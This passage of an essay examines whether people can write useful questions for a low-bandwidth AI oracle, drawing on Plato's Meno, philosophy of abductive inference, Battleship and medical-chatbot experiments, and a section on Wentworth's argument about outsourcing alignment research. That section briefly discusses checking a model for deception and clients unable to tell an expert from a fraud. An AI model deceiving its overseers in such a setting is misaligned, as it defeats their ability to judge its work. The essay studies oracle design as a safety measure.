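Most entrants in Armstrong's contest left out a list or a way to score the answer, but they had little at stake. The bottleneck argument holds only if people who try hard also write poor questions about problems they do not understand. For about 2,400 years, philosophers have discussed the stronger claim that nobody can look for what they do not know.

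### Meno's puzzle

In Plato's *Meno*, a young aristocrat named Meno asks Socrates how people acquire virtue. Socrates replies that he doesn't know what virtue is, and refutes Meno's three attempts to define it. Meno then asks, "How will you aim to search for something you do not know at all?" (translation given in Haslanger 2016, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*). He also asks how Socrates would recognize virtue if he came across it. Socrates restates the objection as a dilemma. People can't search for what they know, because they already have it, and they can't search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

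The usual answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* explains, is that the dilemma ignores everything between complete knowledge and pure ignorance. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) describes an influential reading by the scholars Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, on which an inquirer needs a description that picks out what they are looking for, and someone whose mind is blank has none. But people often have a description without knowing the thing it describes. Police looking for whoever broke a window last night have such a description, even though they don't know who did it.

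Meno's puzzle shows that people who ask an oracle about something they don't understand need at least a description of the target and some way to recognise it. It does not show that they can't ask. A low-bandwidth oracle also requires a list of candidate answers, and Plato's own example shows that producing this list can be much harder than meeting the other two requirements.

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine. The right length is the diagonal of the original square, about 2.83 feet, and Socrates leads him to it with further questions.

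Suppose the boy had instead given an oracle a list of side lengths, from one to eight whole feet, and rewarded it for getting the area close to eight square feet. The oracle would have picked three feet. With ten bits, he could have listed 1,024 lengths between two and three feet and found the side to within a thousandth of a foot. That would be accurate enough to fence a field, but it would give him no reason to think of the diagonal, which solves the problem for every square. In Plato's scene, Socrates asks the questions and already understands geometry, whereas the boy would have to write his own questions for a low-bandwidth oracle.

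### Questions with a false assumption

Ancient physicians blamed many illnesses on an imbalance among four bodily fluids. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, imagines someone asking, "Why does yellow bile cause warm diseases, while phlegm causes cold ones?" The question has no correct answer, because neither fluid causes diseases in this way. A modern doctor would point out the mistake, but a low-bandwidth oracle could only pick the listed reason that earned the most reward.

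Suppose a physician asks the oracle which of the four fluids to drain from a feverish patient, and rewards it if the patient recovers. The oracle picks the least harmful treatment, perhaps draining phlegm, since making a patient cough is safer than bleeding them. The two-bit answer improves the patient's chances a little, but the physician concludes that phlegm causes fevers and becomes more confident in a false theory.

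A false assumption is therefore less harmful when people ask what to do than when they ask why something happens. If the physician lists forty remedies and rewards the oracle when patients recover, the oracle will pick the best of the forty, even if the physician chose them because of a mistaken theory. One of them may work for reasons the physician hasn't thought of.

Questions with only two permitted answers make false assumptions easy to overlook. *In what ways can we can fail to answer a question?* gives the examples "Have you stopped beating your wife?" and "Is personality based on nature or nurture?" Adding "the question is mistaken" as a third answer raises the output from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. But this answer doesn't identify the mistake, and people must still decide how to score it.

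They could also ask about the assumption separately, for example by asking whether draining any fluid shortens a fever. To do that, they must first suspect that the assumption is wrong. Wilholt gives the example of Christopher Columbus, who thought he knew roughly how far Japan was from the Canary Islands. The true distance is almost five times his estimate. Columbus could easily have written a list of distances for an oracle, but he would hardly have used a question on something he thought he knew.

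### Questions that don't matter

The roof of Bielefeld University's main building is covered with pebbles, and Wilholt does not know how many there are. An oracle could use 20 bits to pick the correct number from a list of a million, but nobody would do anything differently as a result.

The value of some questions is harder to judge. One example, similar to one Wilholt gives, is whether an element heavier than any made so far could have a half-life of at least a day. A yes might lead to something useful, while a no would only save people the trouble of looking. Wilholt points out that people choose questions but benefit only from the answers, and they often can't tell what an answer is worth until they have it.

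People who understand a problem poorly may ask about a detail when they have misunderstood something more basic. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno keeps asking whether virtue can be taught, although nobody in the conversation can define it. Socrates eventually takes up the question, arguing first that virtue must be teachable because it is a kind of knowledge, and then that it isn't teachable because nobody seems to teach it. An oracle could have told Meno yes or no, but he still would not have known what he was supposed to learn or teach.

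A human adviser might ask why Meno wanted to know, but a low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list. Even if the question is the wrong one, the oracle can pick the right answer and deserve its reward. Nothing in its output would reveal the mistake, so people may never find out that they should have asked something else.

### The best of a bad lot

Even if people ask an important question with no false assumptions, they may not think of the right answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this to object to a common rule of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states as follows: given evidence E and candidate explanations H1, …, Hn, infer that the one which best explains E is true. Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best candidate may only be "the best of a bad lot".

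*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the point. People can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so to conclude that the best of these is true, they need the extra premise that the true explanation is among them. Van Fraassen saw no reason to think that people have a special gift for including it.

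This applies very directly to an oracle that picks from a list. Suppose the oracle always recognises the true explanation when it sees it. Then

P(the oracle's choice is true) = P(the true explanation is on the list).

If people have a 30% chance of listing the true explanation, the oracle is right 30% of the time, and making it more intelligent doesn't help.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain the unexpected orbits of two planets, and the correct explanation was among the available candidates only for the first. Uranus kept departing from its predicted orbit. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but this one didn't exist. Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, and nobody had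 a better one until Einstein's general relativity in 1915. Le Verrier had no obvious way to tell that the method that had found Neptune would fail for Mercury.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that cases like Mercury are typical of fundamental science. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them yet. Stanford infers that scientists are probably overlooking equally good alternatives now. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly suspected that when two hypotheses fit the facts, there were "probably a thousand more" that people's minds were unfit to conceive.

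The philosopher Philip Kitcher answers doubts of this sort with "give us a rival explanation", after which scientists can decide whether to take it seriously. This is a sensible policy for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't help people writing a list, because they can't include a rival that nobody has produced.

Stanford's evidence is fairly persuasive for fundamental theories, although he admits that history cannot prove his conclusion, and several philosophers dispute it. His conclusion is less worrying for practical questions. Astronomers used Newton's theory to find Neptune, and doctors can list the best available drug without understanding how it works.

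The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposes a more modest rule, to conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others on the list. An honest oracle's answer supports a similarly limited conclusion, that the option it picked is better than the others it was given. That is usually enough when choosing among eight drugs, but it may be worthless when choosing among eight plans to prevent a catastrophe, because all eight could fail.

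Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* distinguishes philosophers who want to repair the rule of picking the best explanation from those who think van Fraassen's objection to it is confused. The oracle's users needn't take sides, because they can give the oracle a bad list of explanations even if there is nothing wrong with the rule.

However, one of the proposed repairs would restrict when people can infer the best explanation. *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) would allow the inference only after they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which is relatively late in an inquiry. If the same holds for an oracle, it will be most reliable after researchers have worked out what the answer could be, and least reliable at the start, when they most want help.

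### Adding "none of these"

An obvious remedy is to add an item saying that every other item is wrong. The list then has to contain a true statement, and the answer needs only a fraction of a bit more, as with the list of eight drugs.

The hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true contains very little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival ether theory. People can add the hypothesis that neither theory is true, but it makes no concrete predictions.

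To see how useful the answer "none of these" can be, suppose astronomers have four explanations for Mercury's orbit. They think each has a 15% chance of being right, which leaves a 40% chance that all four are wrong. They can test one explanation a year, and each test is decisive.

| Help from the oracle | Average years of testing | Chance of finding the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 60% |
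| It must pick one of the four | 1.0 | 60% |
| It may also pick "none of these" | 0.6 | 60% |

Without help, the astronomers need 2.5 years on average if one of the explanations is right and the full four years if none is, so the overall average is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1 years. If an honest oracle always recognises the right explanation, they only need to test its choice. If that explanation fails, the other three must be wrong too, because the oracle would have picked the right one if there were one.

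If people can test the answer, a forced choice can reveal the gap in the list, and a "none of these" option only saves them one pointless test. The option matters much more if they can't test anything, because they might believe a forced choice indefinitely. It doesn't raise the 60% in either case.

People also need a way to reward the answer "none of these". If it earned points only when the right answer was missing from the list, they would have to know the right answer by the end of the episode. They can avoid this by giving it a fixed reward. For example, a listed explanation could earn 1 point if it passes its test and 0 if it fails, while "none of these" always earns 0.5. The oracle will then pick an explanation only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the explanation will pass.

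Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed a similar repair to the original rule, which is to accept the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory or good enough. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". The fixed payment provides one, but it makes the answer "none of these" ambiguous, because an oracle that gives two explanations a 45% chance each will also pick it, although the right explanation is probably on the list.

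People can learn more by dividing the unknown into broad categories. Le Verrier's contemporaries could have listed the possible explanations for Mercury's orbit as "matter we haven't seen", "errors in the observations", "a fault in the law of gravity" and "something else". With two bits, the oracle could have told them that the law of gravity was at fault, more than fifty years before general relativity. Someone would still have had to find the right law, but they could have stopped looking for a planet. This is the best use of a few-bit oracle on a poorly understood problem, although people must understand the problem well enough to divide it up.

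Mathematicians have an advantage here. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that two contradictory theorems of geometry leave no third possibility, so one of them must be true. Physicists had two theories of light, as a swarm of projectiles or as waves in a medium, and Duhem asked whether light could be something else.

### Answers nobody can think of

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger compared two prisoners who escape through tunnels. Tom's guards find the tunnel and the tools, but can't think how he got rid of the dirt. John's guards see two obvious possibilities, since he could have dropped the dirt into a moat or spread it on a garden.

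An oracle can use one bit to tell John's guards what happened. Tom's guards have no plausible answer to put on a list. They are in what Bromberger called a p-predicament, which means they think the question has a right answer, but every answer they can think of faces a decisive objection.

The guards could still ask where the dirt is instead of how Tom moved it. If the prison grounds measure 100 metres by 100 metres, they contain 10,000 one-metre squares, and about 13 bits will identify the square with the most dirt. After looking there, the guards can probably work out the rest. Asking where to look for Mercury's unknown planet would not have worked, because the planet does not exist and every square in the sky would be a wrong answer. People need to know what kind of thing the answer is, even if they can't think of the answer themselves.

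Le Verrier was in what Bromberger called a b-predicament, in which a question has a right answer that the asker cannot conceive of. Tom's guards know they can't write a list of possible answers, but Le Verrier believed he had a good candidate. His position is worse for someone using a low-bandwidth oracle, because he would have written a list and might have trusted the result.

If the oracle had picked "none of these", Le Verrier would have discovered his own ignorance. Wilholt calls a step like this "Socratic progress", and it can be valuable. When the physicist James Clerk Maxwell could not explain some measurements of how gases store heat, he called fully conscious ignorance the "prelude to every real advance in knowledge".

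A problem can go unexplained for decades after scientists notice it. Explaining Maxwell's measurements required quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the twentieth century. Edmond Becquerel discovered the photovoltaic effect, in which light produces electricity, in 1839, and physicists lost interest after about two years although nobody knew its cause. Jan Ingenhousz described Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, in 1784, but scientists gave it only occasional attention until the early twentieth century. Wilholt suggests that scientists neglect such problems when they see no way to attack them. An oracle that answered "none of these" would not have shown them a way.

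There may also be questions that nobody can ask because nobody has the concepts they require. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn uses the title phrase for this limit. Wilholt's example is a physicist in the Aristotelian tradition, who would not have asked what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because that tradition held that heavenly bodies move in circles by nature. Such cases are the strongest support for the premise that poor understanding leads to poor questions, because the person lacks the question as well as the answer.

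People can often reach new concepts by asking questions in terms they already have. Galileo asked what happens when two falling bodies are joined in mid-fall. Anyone in 1600 could have listed "they speed up", "they slow down" and "no change" as possible answers, and an oracle could have picked "no change" with 1.6 bits. That answer is very hard to reconcile with the old view that heavier bodies fall faster. Asking the question required only the idea of joining the two bodies, not Newton's mechanics.

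### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument about present attempts to have AI systems work out how to make AI safe. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A flat sheet can hold at most two mutually perpendicular lines. The expert explains at length why nobody can draw what the client wants, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

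The argument runs as follows.

1. People who can't do a piece of work often don't know what they need, what to ask for or what is possible.
2. So the client and the expert may both believe they have understood each other when they haven't.
3. The client can't tell an expert from a confident fraud. With an AI, this means not knowing which behaviour to reward in training.
4. The client often doesn't notice that the work has failed, and so can't improve it by trial and error.
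5. Making the AI more capable or less deceptive does little about any of this.
6. People are clients of this kind when the work is aligning AI systems much smarter than themselves.

Conclusion: the client's ignorance is probably the main obstacle to handing alignment research to an AI.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. The model says yes. Colleagues examine its internal workings, find that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and decide to trust the answer. They overlook that the model was only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. They asked a reasonable question about deception and answered it correctly, but it wasn't the question that mattered. Wentworth chose a simple error for illustration and expects the real ones to be subtler.

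An AI in this argument can write as much as it likes. Misunderstandings are even harder to clear up with a low-bandwidth oracle, because an oracle that must choose among eight drawings can't object to the request, as the expert in the sketch can.

The difficulty of recognising frauds matters less if the reward depends on something people can measure, such as blood pressure, because then the client doesn't have to judge the oracle's expertise. Without such a measure, the whole design fails if clients don't notice mistakes, because they can't reward success when they can't tell it from failure.

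The claim that people are this ignorant about alignment is the easiest to dispute, since ignorance comes in degrees. Wentworth accepts this and expects a client who knows a little more to do a little better. The main advice is therefore to learn more about alignment oneself. This seems right whether or not people use an oracle, because anyone who knows too little to ask a useful question probably also knows too little to solve the problem alone.

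Wentworth also considers better user interfaces, using the example of a bomber whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the wing flap lever beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. An oracle could similarly come with a form that rejected any question without a list, an episode and a reward, which would have caught most of the contest's incomplete entries. But a form can only guard against mistakes its designer knows about, and it can't help people include an answer that nobody has thought of.

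### Do experts need clients who understand them?

People successfully hire experts for work they could not do themselves, but those experts do things that a low-bandwidth oracle does not. A patient needn't know any surgery to benefit from a surgeon, partly because the surgeon examines the patient, asks where it hurts and refuses to perform operations that would do no good.

People can do without this help if success is obvious. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could have offered a fortune for a cure, but nobody then had a standard way to tell which treatments worked. Even when success is obvious, the users of a low-bandwidth oracle need candidates for it to choose from. Kennedy could leave the rocket to engineers, but these users must find people to design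 a thousand rockets before the oracle can choose one.

A more general reply, from a review of Wentworth's post, is that recognising a good idea is easier than producing one. The reviewer adds that if this were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment could not convince other people of the solution. This is a good reason for optimism about an AI that writes its own proposals. But with a low-bandwidth oracle, people produce the ideas and the oracle recognises the best one, so if the reviewer is right, people are still doing the harder part.

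This overstates the problem in two cases. The first is when people are poor judges of their own ideas, as Girotra and colleagues found. The second is when a program can list the candidates and people only have to test the one the oracle chooses.

The remaining hope is that the answers will teach people to ask better questions. An oracle with free-text output could explain its answers, and the reviewer imagines an AI trained to make its explanations as useful as possible to their audience. But the reviewer doubts that anyone could know whether this training carried over to alignment research, where people can't check the results.

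A low-bandwidth oracle can't explain anything, but people can still learn from its choices. If it keeps picking the projects they ranked last, and those projects keep succeeding, they will discover that their judgement is poor and can look for what the winners have in common. Scientists have made enormous progress by learning from experiments in much the same way, even though a result comes with no explanation and doesn't show whether they should have run a different experiment. An oracle that answered in a minute a question that takes a year to settle by experiment could speed this up a great deal.

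In an experiment, however, people can notice things they weren't looking for, while a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among answers someone has already listed. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by noticing something unexpected, and Hans Christian Ørsted saw a compass needle move near a wire and discovered that an electric current affects a magnet.

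## How well people ask questions in experiments

The history of science shows that people can ask poor questions about things they don't understand, but not how often they do so or how much they lose by it. Psychologists have tried to measure this, mostly with tasks simple enough that the researchers could work out the best question.

### Knowing too little to ask

At a seminar on computer techniques for beginners, Miyake and Norman noticed that the beginners asked few questions, while more expert programmers had many and dominated the discussion. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), they predicted that people would ask the most questions when the material was a little beyond what they knew. They reasoned that experts would have nothing to ask about easy material, and novices wouldn't know what they were missing in hard material.

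They tested this on 60 students who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. Everyone then learned a different editor from a manual while saying every thought and question aloud, but the experimenter never answered. In each group, half the students had an easy manual that began with concrete examples, and half had a hard one that began with abstract concepts.

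| Average questions per student | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained students | 6.5 | 19.1 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and Miyake and Norman conclude that "knowing too little is just as disadvantageous as knowing too much".

The evidence about knowing too little is rather weak, though. Most of the pattern comes from the trained students, who had little to ask about the easy manual. On the hard manual, the novices asked only three fewer questions than the trained students, a small gap given a standard deviation of about ten within each group. The gap is statistically significant only after adjusting for how talkative each student was in a warm-up task, where the novices who later got the hard manual happened to ask the most questions. These novices asked about two fewer questions than Miyake and Norman's regression line predicted, and the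 trained students asked three or four more.

So the novices were probably somewhat short of questions, but they still asked sixteen each. Nobody graded those questions, and an oracle's users need a few good questions more than they need many.

### Measuring how good a question is

To grade questions, researchers usually calculate how much the asker can expect to learn from the answer:

expected information gain = uncertainty before asking − average uncertainty after the answer

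Uncertainty here is entropy, with a term −p log2 p for each possibility.

*Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) illustrates the idea with lost car keys. Suppose a friend knows where your keys are, and you think there is a 1/2 chance they are in the office, 1/4 in the kitchen, 1/8 in the hall and 1/8 in the car. Your uncertainty is 1.75 bits.

| Question | Uncertainty after yes | Uncertainty after no | Average left | Expected gain |
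|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they in the office? | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Are they in the car? | 0 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 0.54 |

A yes to the question about the car would be just as helpful, but you would get one only an eighth of the time. If your friend is allowed to name a place, "Where are they?" is better than both questions, with a gain of 1.75 bits.

When every answer is truthful and each question has one right answer, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, so it also does not depend on whether the answer would change any decision. This is less of a problem in a game where the only goal is to find something.

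### Writing a question and recognising a good one

Rothe and colleagues used a version of the game Battleship in which three ships, each two to four tiles long, are hidden on a six-by-six grid. The ships can be arranged in about 1.6 million ways. Forty people recruited online saw 18 partly uncovered boards and wrote one question about each board. They could ask any question answerable with a single word, number or coordinate, but they could not combine two questions.

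The researchers threw out 13% of the 720 questions because they broke the rules or were ambiguous, and another 3% because they were too difficult to model. They turned the remaining 605 into small programs that computed the answer for any possible board, so they could calculate each question's expected information gain.

Most of the questions were reasonable, and only 3% asked for something the board already showed. Questions about features such as a ship's size or direction yielded 1.26 bits on average, compared with 0.75 for questions about a single tile. People also adapted their questions to the board they saw, since the same questions yielded less information when the researchers paired them with other boards.

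People rarely asked the best questions. On all 18 boards, most questions were middling, well below the best that anyone wrote. The correlation between how informative a question was and how many people asked it was only 0.16.

Other people then ranked six of these questions for each board, and did far better.

| Task | People | Average correlation with information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a question (all questions) | 40 | 0.16 |
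| Writing a question (only the six later used for ranking) | 40 | −0.04 |
| Ranking six ready-made questions | 45 | 0.89 |
| Ranking, then using the answer to earn money | 41 | 0.87 |

Rothe and colleagues conclude from this difference that the bottleneck is thinking of a good question rather than judging one. The people in these experiments could mostly recognize a good question when they were shown one.

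However, the correlations probably exaggerate the gap. The 0.89 comes from averaging the rankings of 45 people, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The figures for writing measure popularity, so they would be low even if everybody wrote a decent question, as long as most people wrote the same one. Something like this happened, since 185 of the 605 questions asked how many tiles long a particular ship was.

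People also left much of the permitted output unused. Of the 605 questions in the list, 327 (54%) had a yes or no answer, which can provide at most one bit. Only 8% asked for a coordinate, which on this grid can provide up to log2 36, or about 5.2 bits. One of the best questions was "At what location is the top left part of the purple ship?", because the answer gives the ship's position and often hints at its length and direction. On one board, four people asked this, and the researchers admit that they had not thought of it themselves. Before deciding whether to allow an oracle one bit or five, designers might check whether its users can write questions that make use of five.

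### Why the best questions are rare

Lack of effort is one possible explanation, since people earned 20 cents for every valid question, however uninformative. Rothe and colleagues reply that unmotivated people would have ranked the questions badly as well. This isn't entirely convincing, because ranking six questions takes much less effort than inventing a good one.

Another possibility is that people only needed to see one good example. The researchers doubt this, since even readers who have seen all the examples in their article will find it hard to invent a better question. But an oracle's users can reuse questions that others have invented. The "top left" question works on any board with a hidden ship, so anyone who has seen it once can keep using it. For problems that come up repeatedly, such as choosing a drug or finding a bug, a collection of good questions might remove much of the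 gap. It would help less with a new kind of problem.

Rothe and colleagues prefer the explanation that there are too many possible questions to search through, so people stop at one that seems good enough. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) builds a model of the same game on a similar idea. The model draws k candidate questions and asks the most informative one. If the best question has a 5% chance of coming to mind on each attempt, somebody who thinks of ten questions and picks the best will ask it 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of the time, compared with 5% for somebody who asks the first question they think of. This generously assumes that the ten attempts are independent, but it suggests that people should write several questions before they use an oracle even once.

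People can also judge whether a question suits their purpose. Rothe and colleagues calculated a second score for each question, based on how many mistakes it would prevent when players guessed the rest of the board. In the two ranking experiments, this score predicted choices better than information gain did for 36 of 45 people and 30 of 41 people. In a 2019 follow-up, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found that people also took account of new goals and earlier answers when judging questions.

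### Questions to a one-bit partner

In that study, people wrote only one question per board and never learned the answer. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had 42 people play whole games in pairs. A captain tries to sink four ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid in at most 40 shots. The captain may also ask up to 15 questions of a partner who sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no, and so is in effect a one-bit oracle. The researchers limited the answers to yes or no to stop captains from asking for the coordinates of every ship.

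The partners were not perfect oracles, because they answered only 92.5% of the questions correctly. When scoring the captains' questions, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong. If H is the entropy of a yes/no answer, the best possible question then gains

H(0.5) − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The captains' questions gained 0.351 bits on average (median 0.411), which is 66% of the maximum. The average question was about as informative as one whose answer the captain could already predict with 80% confidence. Only 2.8% of the questions gained nothing, according to Grand and colleagues' results table.

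At that rate, people need about one and a half times as many questions as a perfect asker, which is a fairly mild penalty if extra questions are easy to ask. But the captains also asked too few, using an average of 8.2 of their 15 questions per game, although asking did not use up any shots. Multiplying the averages gives a gain of about 2.9 bits per game from their questions, out of a possible 8.0. Pairs who asked more questions also shot more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 21 pairs, though careful players may simply do both.

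Asking good questions was only part of the task, because captains also had to use the answers. The researchers scored each game from 0 to 1 for finding all the ship tiles while wasting few shots. People scored 0.615 on average. A simple program that asked no questions, and always fired at the tile most likely to contain a ship, scored 0.614. So people needed eight questions to do as well as a program that just calculated the odds correctly. (The AI model GPT-5, which asked about as many questions as people did, scored 0.716.)

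This loss would arise if the oracle's answer only narrowed a search that people had to finish themselves, but not if the oracle picked the best option directly, since people could then take its advice.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Medicine is a more realistic test than Battleship, because Battleship players know the rules and what a solution looks like, while patients often know much less about their illness. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or, in a control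 group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

The models did very well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario and asked them directly, but people who used the same models did badly.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
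| Mentioned by the model while chatting with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with chatbots, and the two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

The middle row of the table shows roughly where the loss occurred. On average, the share fell from 95% to 69% at the stage where the chatbot could mention a relevant condition, and then to below 34.5% when people gave their answers. So less than half of the loss, about 26 of at least 60 percentage points, can have come from the chatbot failing to mention the right condition. The rest came when people left a correct suggestion out of their answers. This division isn't exact, because a vague description may also have led the chatbot to bury the right suggestion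 among wrong ones.

Both users and chatbots contributed to the 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not. The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after hearing more details, and in two others they focused on an unimportant term such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how much of the 26 points came from users and how much from chatbots, but users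 leaving out information seems to have been a common problem.

The results improved when the researchers had AI systems play the patient instead of human participants, which also suggests that the participants contributed to the failures.

Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the chatbot's replies. People who use a low-bandwidth oracle can ask only closed questions. They also would not get follow-up questions like the chatbot's, which prompted some of these users to mention a symptom they had left out.

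The choice of what to do comes closest to the low-bandwidth design. It has five possible answers, or about 2.3 bits, and doctors wrote both the scenario and the answers. Given the full scenario, the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People therefore lost about a third of the models' advantage over guessing, even though they didn't have to write the candidate answers.

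### Does expertise help?

Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors gained little or nothing from AI help. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those who didn't. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. If people get little from AI mainly because they ask poor questions, these experts should have gained much more.

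Doctors know how to describe a patient, so they are unlikely to have struggled with what to ask. They probably had more trouble deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgement. A doctor who overrules the AI whenever they disagree gains nothing from it, however good the question was.

This suggests a limit on oracles that the bottleneck argument leaves out, which is that people can write an excellent question, get the right answer and then ignore it. A few-bit answer may be especially easy to ignore because it comes with no explanation. Users could commit in advance to following the oracle's choice, but then they would have to be confident that the question, the list and the reward were all correct.

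### From games and medical scenarios to oracles

The bottleneck argument assumes that people write poor questions *because* they don't understand the problem. None of these experiments quite tests that assumption. Miyake and Norman varied how much people understood, but only counted their questions. The Battleship researchers graded the questions, but all their players understood the game. Bean and colleagues came closest, although they did not compare people who knew more medicine with people who knew less.

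In the Battleship experiments, people wrote mediocre questions even though they knew every rule and could in principle have listed every possible board. Oracle users who understand their problem less well would presumably write worse questions, but these studies did not measure how much worse.

The players also had an easier job than an oracle's users would. The game supplied the possible answers and the measure of success, so players only had to write the question. Most entrants in Armstrong's contest left out the list of possible answers and the reward.

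In other ways the experiments understate how well people could question an oracle. Most participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on each task for a small payment. A government with a superintelligent oracle could have a hundred specialists work on a single question for a year, test it on weaker systems, and look for missing information. However, participants in the medical study had every relevant symptom written down in front of them, and many still failed to pass this information on. Specialists working on a problem that nobody understands would not have the relevant information listed for them.

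How much harm a poor question does also depends on the problem. In Battleship, a captain who asks a weak question can make up for it by asking another, because any informative answer rules out some of the possible boards. A patient who doesn't mention the key symptom may get confident advice about the wrong illness and have no reason to ask again. Problems that people don't understand are probably more like the patient's, since people can't tell which omitted details were important.

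People ranked ready-made questions well, which is the most encouraging result because it suggests that someone else could write questions for people to choose from. But these questions were about a game they understood. In the medical study, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

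## Letting the oracle help write the questions

The Battleship players ranked ready-made questions much better than they wrote their own, so an oracle's users might do well if somebody else supplied the questions. Other people or a different AI system could supply them, but the obvious candidate is the oracle itself. The third premise of the bottleneck argument excludes this because any help from the oracle is also output. How much this matters depends on the kind of help people accept.

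### Asking what to ask

Several people who answered Armstrong's calls for questions suggested asking the oracle what to ask. Two of the twelve questions in the comment he turned away did so, in less than 100 words. In Armstrong's 2012 discussion, one commenter wanted to ask which questions would be best by the commenter's own values. Someone replied by imagining the oracle's answer, which was to ask exactly that question. Commenters then tried asking only for the answer to the best question, and the reply was "42".

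After the 2019 contest, a commenter on *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* asked which question had the answer that would influence the future most. The mock reply was a question about how to make a swarm of superintelligent nanobots from household items. The answer to that question would certainly be influential, but the commenter hadn't specified that the influence should be good.

Philosophers call the circular version the Paradox of the Question. *The Paradox of the Question* (Markosian, 1997) describes an angel who visits a conference of the world's leading philosophers and offers to answer one question truthfully, giving them a day to choose it. Some want to ask whether to check a car's oil when the car is hot or cold, but the others think this would waste the opportunity. Since they don't know which important question is best, they look for a way to get the angel to tell them.

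- They could ask what the best question is and what its answer is, but the angel would count this as two questions.
- They could ask only what the best question is, but then they would probably never get to ask it.
- They could ask only for the answer to the best question, but the angel might say "seven".

Finally, a young logician suggests asking for an ordered pair of the best question and its answer. The angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving, and then he disappears.

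*On the Paradox of the Question* (Sider, 1997) shows that the reply can't be true, even though it sounds truthful. If it were, the philosophers would have asked the best possible question. But they learned nothing from the answer and would have done better to ask about the oil, so their question wasn't the best.

If someone asks for the pair made up of the best question and its answer, a correct reply would have to name some other question, such as how to end world hunger, and answer it. The asker would then learn how to end world hunger and also that this was the best thing to ask. Asking for the pair is therefore at least as good as asking about hunger, so the hunger question can't be the single best one either.

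Sider then tries asking for *one* of the best questions with one of its answers. If this request is among the best questions, the angel may truthfully return the useless pair. A plain question about hunger carries no such risk, so the request can't be among the best. But if it isn't among the best, the risk disappears and the request is as good as any other. Sider does not know how to resolve this contradiction.

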